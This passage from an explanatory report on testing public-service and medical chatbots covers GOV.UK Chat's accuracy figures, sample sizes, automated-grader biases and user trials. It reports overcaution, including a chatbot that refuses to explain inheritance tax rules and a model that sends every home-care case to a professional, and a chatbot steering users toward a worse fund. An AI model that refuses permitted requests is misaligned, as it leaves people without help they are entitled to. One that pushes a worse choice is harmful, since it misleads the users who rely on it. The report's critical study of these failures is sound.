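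User satisfaction barely changed over the same period. In the first test, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later survey of app users, 73% found them useful and 64% were satisfied. The surveys were small, and slow answers may have lowered satisfaction. Still, the results fit what we would expect if users cannot see most errors, and they are a good reason not to accept satisfaction scores in place of expert marking.

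The most important omission from the published results is how serious the remaining errors are. The service performs well if one answer in ten lacks a helpful extra, but not if one in ten lacks the condition that decides whether someone can claim. The Government Digital Service also doesn't say how many answers the 90% is based on, whether the questions came from real users or were prepared, or how often the experts agreed. Subject experts and automated graders shared the marking, but the proportions aren't given. The results aren't broken down by topic, and an average that includes driving licences is of little use to someone with a tax question. The team reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but doesn't name the assistants or give their scores.

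Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in March 2026 that the chatbot's effectiveness is assessed partly through "independent evaluation". She did not name the evaluator or give a result. The team has a fair reason to keep its current test questions private, because developers could train future models on them. It could still publish retired questions, with the chatbot's answers and the experts' marks.

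### One set of answers, four accuracy figures

A chatbot with GOV.UK Chat's published rates would decline 120 of 1,000 in-scope questions and answer the other 880. Of those answers, 792 would be fully correct and 88 would be faulty. This example assumes that 60 of the faulty answers are true but incomplete and 28 contain a false statement.

| Marking rule | Declined questions left out | Declined questions counted as failures |
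|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers count as wrong | 792 of 880 = 90.0% | 792 of 1,000 = 79.2% |
| Incomplete answers count as right | 852 of 880 = 96.8% | 852 of 1,000 = 85.2% |

An organisation could truthfully advertise any of these figures as its accuracy. The 90.0% helps someone who already has an answer decide how far to trust it. The 79.2% is the chance that someone with an in-scope question gets a full and correct answer. For GOV.UK Chat itself, the second figure is only a guess, because the Government Digital Service doesn't say whether its accuracy and answer rates come from the same questions. Publishing the counts would let readers work out whichever figure they need.

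Incomplete answers also vary in how safe they are. When GOV.UK lacks a full answer, GOV.UK Chat may give a partial one and acknowledge the gap. That is much safer than an answer that leaves out a condition but seems complete. A marking rule that puts both in one category hides this difference.

Human markers should also decide which questions are in scope, without seeing how the chatbot handled them. If the chatbot's own software decides, any question it wrongly rejects as out of scope is left out of the calculation, which makes both accuracy and answer rate look better than they are.

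### Accuracy against answer rate

Suppose the developers make the chatbot in the table more cautious, so that it declines another 100 questions, 40 of which would have had faulty answers. Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 93.8%, because 732 of the remaining 780 answers are correct. But 60 people who would have had a correct answer now get none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the 40 faulty answers would have done and whether the 60 people can easily get help elsewhere.

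As a rough rule, if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the chatbot should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. If the harm is 99 times as great, the chance must exceed 99%. Because the harm varies by topic, a single threshold for the whole service is a poor choice. Test scores for each topic can show where the chatbot should answer freely and where it should refer users to a person or an official page.

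According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot's developers prefer a partial answer or none to a misleading one. This can exasperate users. A Which? writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". On her third attempt, the chatbot suggested rephrasing the question, but it still wouldn't answer when she did. Refusing to recommend a tax strategy is defensible, but GOV.UK has general guidance on inheritance tax, and a chatbot could explain the rules.

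A chatbot can ease the trade-off by asking the user a question. In the website pilot, some users got no answer because the chatbot couldn't confidently answer their questions as phrased. The team then enabled it to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. For the heating question, "Do you have any other income?" would have been better than a confident no or a refusal. Single questions can't test this properly, so the test set also needs short conversations with the user's next reply written in advance.

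Release criteria should set a minimum for both accuracy and the share of questions answered, because a team can raise one by lowering the other. If the only target is accuracy, a chatbot can meet it by answering almost nothing.

### Results since the launch

The team has published little about performance in public use. GOV.UK Chat became available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026, and more than 7,800 people had tried it by the official launch on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gives no figure. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, so the potential audience was already much larger than the number who had tried the chatbot.

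The Government Digital Service's August post, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), covers screens and introductory messages and gives no new accuracy figure. It describes the risk of inaccuracy as "small" and "unavoidable". "Unavoidable" is fair, but one inaccurate answer in ten is not obviously a small risk when the question is about a tax bill.

Outside testers have found good answers as well as bad ones. LITRG praised a reply about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. The reply gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, warned that other factors might still require a return, and explained how people pay the tax without one. Which? got a detailed answer about who must join Making Tax Digital, the new digital tax reporting system, and when they must join. The chatbot had not mentioned those rules in its answer about rental income, although they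 apply to landlords. It evidently had the information but did not identify it as relevant to that question.

LITRG's tests suggested that the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax. LITRG acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the government's, and it chose the questions itself rather than at random, so its result doesn't refute the official figure. Both could be right if, for example, tax made up a third of all questions and the chatbot scored 80% on tax and 95% on everything else, which would give 90% overall.

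## How many test answers are enough, and how far automated marking can be trusted

A test score depends partly on which questions the test includes. A chatbot that gets 90 of 100 answers right might have got 86 or 94 right on another 100 questions from the same source. A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, the method gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The Wilson method, for example, gives a range of 83% to 94% for 90 correct answers out of 100, and 88% to 92% for 900 out of 1,000.

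Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many answers. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula for planning a test:

**answers needed = 1.96² × expected accuracy × (1 − expected accuracy) ÷ margin of error²**

An organisation that expects 80% accuracy and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points needs about 246 answers. If it expects 90%, it needs 139 answers for a margin of 5 points, 865 for 2 points and 3,458 for 1 point. If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy figure came from all 1,338 answers reviewed in its second pilot, the margin would be less than 2 points.

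The simplest way to calculate an interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable for small tests. If a chatbot gets every answer right, this method gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the chatbot is certain to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent instead.

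### What a test without errors can rule out

No number of correct answers proves that a chatbot never makes mistakes, but enough of them can put an upper limit on its likely error rate. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of getting 299 independent answers right in a row is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. A clean run of 299 therefore rules out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The *rule of three* approximates this limit for other test sizes. After n answers without an error, the true error rate may still be as high as about 3/n.

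| Answers, all correct | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 17% |
| 91 | about 3.2% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The first two rows match the short and full test sets for AVA, Alaska's probate chatbot. Even a perfect result on the short set would be compatible with an error rate of one in six. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 answers if none are wrong, and 473 if one is.

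Drug safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of 300 error-free answers concern appeals, the error rate on appeals could still be about 14%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a result of zero also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked. If markers don't notice that a chatbot's answers leave out conditions, they will count those answers as correct.

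### Pass marks and comparisons

A chatbot can pass a test on a sample of answers even if its true rate of problematic answers is above the pass mark. The University of Utah's quit-smoking chatbot could pass with up to 5 problematic answers in 100. A chatbot with a true rate of 8% would pass that test about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would fail about 21% of the time. Retesting makes a wrong pass more likely. A team that revised the 8% chatbot without improving it would have about a 45% chance of passing at least one of three tests. A team should therefore set the pass mark well below the rate it can tolerate, and report how many times it ran the test.

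Small comparisons are even less reliable. In a Canadian audit of tax chatbots, one chatbot got two of six questions right and another got five. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples and treats the answers as independent, shows that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this unusual would arise by chance about 24% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.24). Researchers usually want less than 5%.

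Bowyer and colleagues warn that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples. Their Bayesian method gives about a 95% probability that the second chatbot is better, but the gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to more than 70 percentage points. Six questions may therefore be enough to suggest which chatbot is better, but not by how much. Comparing the chatbots question by question often gives a sharper result, but it doesn't help here. In the best case for the second chatbot, it got everything right that the first did, plus three more, and three differences would all favour the same chatbot a quarter of the time by luck.

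### When the true uncertainty is larger

All of these calculations assume independent answers to questions that represent real use. Related questions break the first assumption. Suppose a test set has 300 questions, made up of 60 questions in five wordings each. A chatbot that gets one wording wrong will probably get some of the others wrong too. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 60 independent answers, and the highest error rate compatible with a clean result would rise from 1% to nearly 5%. More generally:

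**effective number of answers = number of answers ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)**

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers carry as much information as 100 independent answers, and the limit is about 3%. The same reduction applies to the Portuguese team's reworded questions.

Running one question repeatedly shows how stable its answer is, but provides no evidence about other questions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times to test whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%.

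Repeating a test matters most when a team wants to know whether an update has improved its chatbot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test in which one set-up of a coding system initially led another by 0.054 points. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035. Most of the original lead had come from one task, and the advantage on that task disappeared over the repeated runs.

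For a dangerous question, a team should look for rare bad answers as well as checking the usual answer. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 20 runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for that question is below 1%, the team needs 299 answers, all harmless.

A larger sample cannot compensate for unrepresentative questions. It only measures the wrong thing more precisely.

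### Sampling by risk

An organisation can learn more from a limited number of marked answers if it groups the questions by risk and takes a random sample from each group, with extra questions from the high-risk groups. To estimate overall accuracy, it then weights each group's result by that group's share of real use.

The earlier chatbot scored 95% on ordinary questions and 70% on dangerous ones, and dangerous topics made up 1% of real use. Weighting these scores by real use gives an overall accuracy of 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 70%, or about 94.8%. The test included 200 dangerous questions, which put accuracy on those topics between 63% and 76%. A random sample of 1,000 questions would have included only about ten dangerous ones, and seven correct answers out of ten would leave a range of 40% to 89%.

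Checking extra answers from rare groups makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a large multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence, then simulated human checks of 200 of them. The typical error in the estimate of overall accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, and 2.5 points when they checked each group in proportion to its size. When a chatbot's answers have consequences, severe errors matter more than a precise average, so some loss of overall precision is usually worth accepting.

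Sampling by risk still leaves a lot to mark. At five minutes an answer, 2,995 answers would take an expert about 250 hours.

### Automated graders and their biases

An *automated grader* is a language model that marks another model's answers. The team gives it the question, the answer, the marking rule and often a reference answer, and the grader returns a verdict. It can mark thousands of answers overnight, but its mistakes follow patterns, so they do not average out as the test grows.

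Leniency is the most worrying pattern for release decisions. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on school students' faulty programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the 14 models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall agreement with the experts still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

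With a grader this lenient, a chatbot's score barely falls when its answers get worse. If the grader accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a chatbot with 90% accuracy scores about 94%. If its accuracy drops to 80%, it makes twice as many errors but still scores about 92%.

Answer length also affects automated graders' scores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), automated graders' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This is harmless when the goal is to measure wordiness, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes graders that prefer longer answers even when these are less clear or less accurate. Such a grader would reward a chatbot for adding irrelevant conditions that make the important one harder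 to find.

Automated graders also tend to favour text written by models. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 scored replies to patients written with GPT-4 above clinicians' drafts. Models from Google and Meta favoured the same replies, so the preference may be for machine-written prose in general rather than for GPT-4's own style.

When an automated grader chooses the better of two texts, its choice can depend on which text comes first. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six graders on German hospital documents. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of verdicts, depending on the grader. A team that uses a grader to choose between two chatbots should therefore run every comparison in both orders. The problem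 does not arise when the grader marks one answer at a time.

Using several graders helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. In Jain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of all 14 graders caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four graders overrule the rest raised the share to 31%.

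### Correcting a grader's score

If a team knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the score. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed score combines the two:

**observed score = s × true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy)**

Solving for the true accuracy gives:

**true accuracy = (observed score − f) ÷ (s − f)**

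Suppose a grader passes 98% of right answers (s) and 50% of wrong ones (f), and passes 90% of a chatbot's answers overall. The chatbot's true accuracy is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (0.98 − 0.50), or about 83%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 833 are right, and the grader passes 817 of them. It also passes 83 of the 167 wrong answers, for a total of 900.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace this correction to a 1978 method for medical screening tests. They also show that an uncorrected score can be too low when the chatbot is so accurate that the right answers the grader rejects outnumber the wrong ones it accepts. With s at 98% and f at 50%, the score is too high whenever the true accuracy is below about 96%.

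To estimate s and f, experts mark a sample of answers that the grader also marks. Suppose they mark another 200 answers from the same source, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and find 167 right and 33 wrong. The estimate of f then rests on only the 33 wrong answers, so if it comes out at 50%, the true value could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. The chatbot's accuracy would be 87.5% if f were 34%, and 75% if f were 66%.

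Lee and colleagues' formula combines all the sources of uncertainty. The table shows its result for this example, alongside the results of three other ways of using the same marks.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score on 1,000 answers, uncorrected | 90% | ±2 points |
| Experts' marks on 200 answers, without the grader | 83% | ±5 points |
| Grader's score, corrected with s and f | 83% | ±8 points |
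| Grader's score, minus its average excess over the experts' marks | 83% | ±5 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest range, but the whole range is too high. The s and f correction fixes this bias but is less precise than using the experts' 200 marks alone. The method in the last row subtracts the average gap between the grader's and the experts' verdicts on the 200 shared answers. It is only slightly more precise than the experts' marks alone.

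The method in the last row also needs the experts' sample to have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the main test. Lee and colleagues found that its result is biased if the mixes differ. The s and f correction does not need this, so a team can add wrong answers to the experts' sample to measure f more precisely. But the correction assumes that the added errors are as hard to spot as the chatbot's current ones. Blatant errors from an old prototype, for example, would make the grader look better than it is.

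Using a grader can therefore take more expert time than it saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models mark one another's answers to about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human marks than human marking alone to reach the same precision. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken about four times as many human marks as human marking alone. On a second test, which included images, no pairing would have reduced the number of human marks needed. Lee and colleagues also found no saving when graders predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, though the strongest grader came close, and one grader did save effort on an easier task.

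Automated graders are still useful during development, when a team has to check hundreds of small revisions and needs quick feedback more than an exact figure. For the accuracy figure that supports release, the team is often better off having experts mark a few hundred answers.

### How closely graders match experts

The best results come from automated graders that have a narrow task and the relevant evidence. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested one at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. From March to August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with a chatbot about their operations. Two doctors marked each exchange independently and resolved disagreements together, consulting a third doctor where necessary. The grader used the doctors' marking scheme, along with approved clinical guidance. The researchers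 had refined its instructions on 132 invented questions and then left them unchanged.

The grader accepted 94.6% of the answers that the doctors judged right and 9.8% of those they judged wrong. The chatbot's accuracy was 71.1% by the grader's marks and 72.2% by the doctors'. According to Choi and colleagues' formula, a grader this good could, in ideal conditions, reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half.

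The chatbot and the grader both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make the same mistakes. Patients contributed more than 11 exchanges each on average, and Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this, so their intervals may be too narrow.

Automated graders are worse at judging completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as graders on two sets of medical answers. The graders ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, where 50% is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Even when a grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time.

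Giving graders a list of required facts for each question might help, but this study cannot establish whether it does. Graders performed at chance when they wrote the lists themselves. They scored much better with lists written by clinicians, but DeLucia and colleagues set those results aside because the verdicts treated as correct came from another model applying the same lists. The strongest grader they tested, GPT-5 Mini, dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

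Other studies give mixed results. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a grader and a senior eye doctor marked 640 answers. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.79 on accuracy but only 0.44 on completeness. Kappa between two doctors on completeness was only 0.57, so part of the difficulty is that completeness is hard to judge. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, however, reports substantial agreement with doctors on both correctness and completeness for a rheumatology chatbot, but weak agreement on whether answers followed guidelines.

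Safety can be harder still, because experts may not agree on what it means. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), three nutrition experts rated 50 answers to questions in Indonesian. Their average safety scores were 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66, and their kappa was only 0.16. Both automated graders rated safety well above the experts' consensus. When experts disagree this much, there is no reliable value of s or f to estimate until the team settles the marking rule.

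The choice of automated grader also matters. When Pakull and colleagues tested graders on finding clinical errors in letters to patients, the best set-up found 90% of the errors and the worst found 13%. The set-up that found the most errors also agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it raised more false alarms. Replacing the expert panel with a grader changed which of two summaries won in 41.7% of comparisons.

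A deploying organisation therefore has to check a grader on its own questions, in its own language, and against its own experts. Jarmak advises repeating the check whenever the subject, marking rule, answer format or model changes. The organisation should also measure s and f separately for dangerous topics, since a grader that detects wrong office addresses may still miss wrong appeal deadlines.

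### Estimating rare failures

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot took about 9,800 questions a day in its first months. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would happen about once a day, but a test of 300 answers would almost certainly miss it.

A grader can narrow the search for dangerous answers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers contain a dangerous error, and the grader flags nine of them along with 2% of the rest. Experts then find nine dangerous answers by reading about 209 instead of all 10,000. But they still don't know how many the grader missed. If they check 300 of the 9,791 unflagged answers and find no errors, then by the rule of three the error rate in that group could still be as high as about 1%, or nearly 100 dangerous answers.

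Researchers have found ways to estimate how often rare failures occur using fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, so the harmful ones count for less. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They use its internal signals to identify partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and generate more continuations from those.

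Both methods need access to the model's internals, which an organisation that rents a model from a supplier usually lacks. They also look for failures that arise by chance as the model writes. A chatbot whose copy of a page is out of date may give the same wrong tax threshold every time, and testers would find that error by asking about the threshold.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) comes closer to that problem. It measures how likely the model is to fail on each question in a small test, then uses the pattern among the highest-risk questions to forecast the risk across the much larger number that users will ask. This works only if the test questions resemble future ones, and a change in tax law or a new benefit can quickly make them outdated. Forecasts can also be too low or too high, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues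 that researchers should account for both errors when scoring them, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate can lead auditors to investigate one that rarely happens.

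## Testing whether people act correctly on the answers

Grading a chatbot's answers doesn't measure what people do after reading them, such as paying a bill, missing a deadline or deciding not to see a doctor, and the benefit or harm comes from those actions. People can make wrong decisions even with a chatbot that does well in tests, because they leave out a necessary fact, misread the reply or choose the wrong one of several suggestions. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people the chatbot and check what they decide.

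### The Oxford trial

The fullest test of this kind is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Oxford. It gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

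The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

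| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

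When tested alone, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical questions.

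The course of action matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, and the drop there was about 12 points, compared with 60 for conditions. Part of the larger drop may come from the marking rule, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to match. The models alone chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time, so even people who followed them perfectly would often have gone to the wrong service.

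### Where the information was lost

Information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the chatbot and when they used its replies. The models named a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations with participants. Roughly half of the participants who had seen a relevant condition then left it out of their final answer.

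Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

Two participants received a scenario describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, though both had read this in the scenario. The first presumably didn't realise that it mattered.

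Participants had difficulty choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than the chatbots at separating right suggestions from wrong ones. Some of the chatbots' mistakes had nothing to do with the user. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

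### Exam questions and simulated users

Cheaper tests, such as exam questions, would have missed most of the participants' errors. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave the right answer.

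The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated ones. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three chatbots. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far better than real people. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the course of action. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing a course of action, and did not predict which ones they would find hard when naming conditions.

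A model playing a patient probably describes its symptoms in a better order than a worried person would, and is probably more likely to read the whole reply. Simulated users can still reveal some faults cheaply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions before it advises and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. A chatbot that fails such a check needs more work before anyone recruits participants. Real people may still misunderstand a chatbot that passes.

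### What the trial leaves open

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The researchers acknowledge that better models might close the gap with users or only make it more obvious.

The illnesses were also invented. Participants received £2.25 and had no pain, fear or sick child to distract them. A real patient would have more reason to read carefully, but would have to notice the symptoms without a written list. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. The ten scenarios mostly covered common conditions, so the results may not hold for rare ones.

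The trial found no significant difference in the course of action, but a chatbot could have helped or harmed a few people in every hundred without the trial detecting it. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, and a little more if each person's two answers tend to be right or wrong together.

### Trials with newer models

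None of the newer trials repeats the Oxford design with a current model, so nobody knows whether the gap has narrowed for medical decisions. Those trials do suggest what widens or narrows it.

In the largest one, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google let 13,917 Fitbit users discuss their real symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. In one version, the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information over several turns. The chatbot was counted as right if its five suggested diagnoses included the one a health professional had given, which 1,228 participants reported. The four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The two that followed the questions doctors learn to ask were right in 77.5% of cases, and the two that devised their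 own in 72.1%.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover facts that users leave out, although some participants may have already known their diagnosis and described their symptoms accordingly. It provides little evidence about whether people act correctly on the answers, because Breda and colleagues assessed the chatbot's diagnoses rather than what people did about them. Google has tested another system, AMIE, with patients at a primary care clinic, but under supervision (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026)).

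Newer models do not necessarily give better advice about seeking care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 versions on real cases and found no improvement in average accuracy. GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode recognised 99% of the cases that needed medical care, but it also recommended professional care in every case that could have been managed at home. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. These tests had no users, so they measure only the quality of the advice, not whether people would act on it correctly.

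In a study of financial decisions, a chatbot influenced people's choices whether its advice was good or bad. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two index funds, one of which was better however the market moved because of the funds' fees. When a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one was 29.3 points lower. Human advisers on commission moved people in the same directions, but less. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, and disclosing the bank's financial interest, did not weaken its influence.

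The results probably differ from those of the medical task because participants choosing between two funds had few facts to convey, and the chatbot pressed a single recommendation instead of offering a list. In a task this simple, users who get a correct answer usually make the correct decision, but they have no safeguard against an incorrect one.

Users may also begin with a false belief, and a chatbot can strengthen it. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), people discussed a financial misconception they held. A chatbot told to correct the misconception moved their belief by about 49 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with people who did an unrelated task. A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception did not correct it, and 27.6% of people came to believe it more strongly, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. The study measured belief, not spending.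 Still, someone who asks a tax chatbot how to claim an allowance that does not apply to them needs the chatbot to challenge that assumption.

For public services, the closest evidence comes from staff. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, and most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance to control how many were right.

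| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

More accurate suggestions helped caseworkers a great deal, but once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, theirs fell increasingly behind it because they rejected many correct suggestions. On hard questions, even caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got just 65% right. The caseworkers also didn't have to question the chatbot themselves, the step at which the Oxford participants lost so much accuracy. In a later 14-week pilot of a real chatbot for caseworkers, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

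In law, there is more argument than evidence. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) contends that people without lawyers give chatbots the inputs most likely to produce errors and are also the least able to spot them. The Oxford conversations make this plausible, but an experiment is still needed to measure how often such people miss a deadline or file the wrong form.

### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

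The American adults in Warren and colleagues' experiment rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. People did only slightly better in experiments that required them to make decisions. Gosciak and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors became more accurate overall with a model's help but, despite their expertise, also accepted some of the deliberate errors in its answers.

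Clarifying questions help a chatbot get the facts it needs, but they can make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people chatbot recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one. Participants accepted 39% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, but those who had first answered two questions from the chatbot accepted 52%. They also spent about 55 seconds reading instead of 81. They were especially likely to accept an error on a subject the chatbot had asked about, perhaps because they assumed it had handled that subject properly.

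A team can calculate this trade-off. If users accept 52% of wrong answers instead of 39%, clarifying questions must cut the number of wrong answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted errors the same. A chatbot with a 10% error rate would have to reduce it to 7.5%. The gain in the Fitbit study suggests this is achievable for questions about symptoms, but a tax or benefits team would have to measure how clarifying questions change both its chatbot's error rate and the share of wrong answers users accept.

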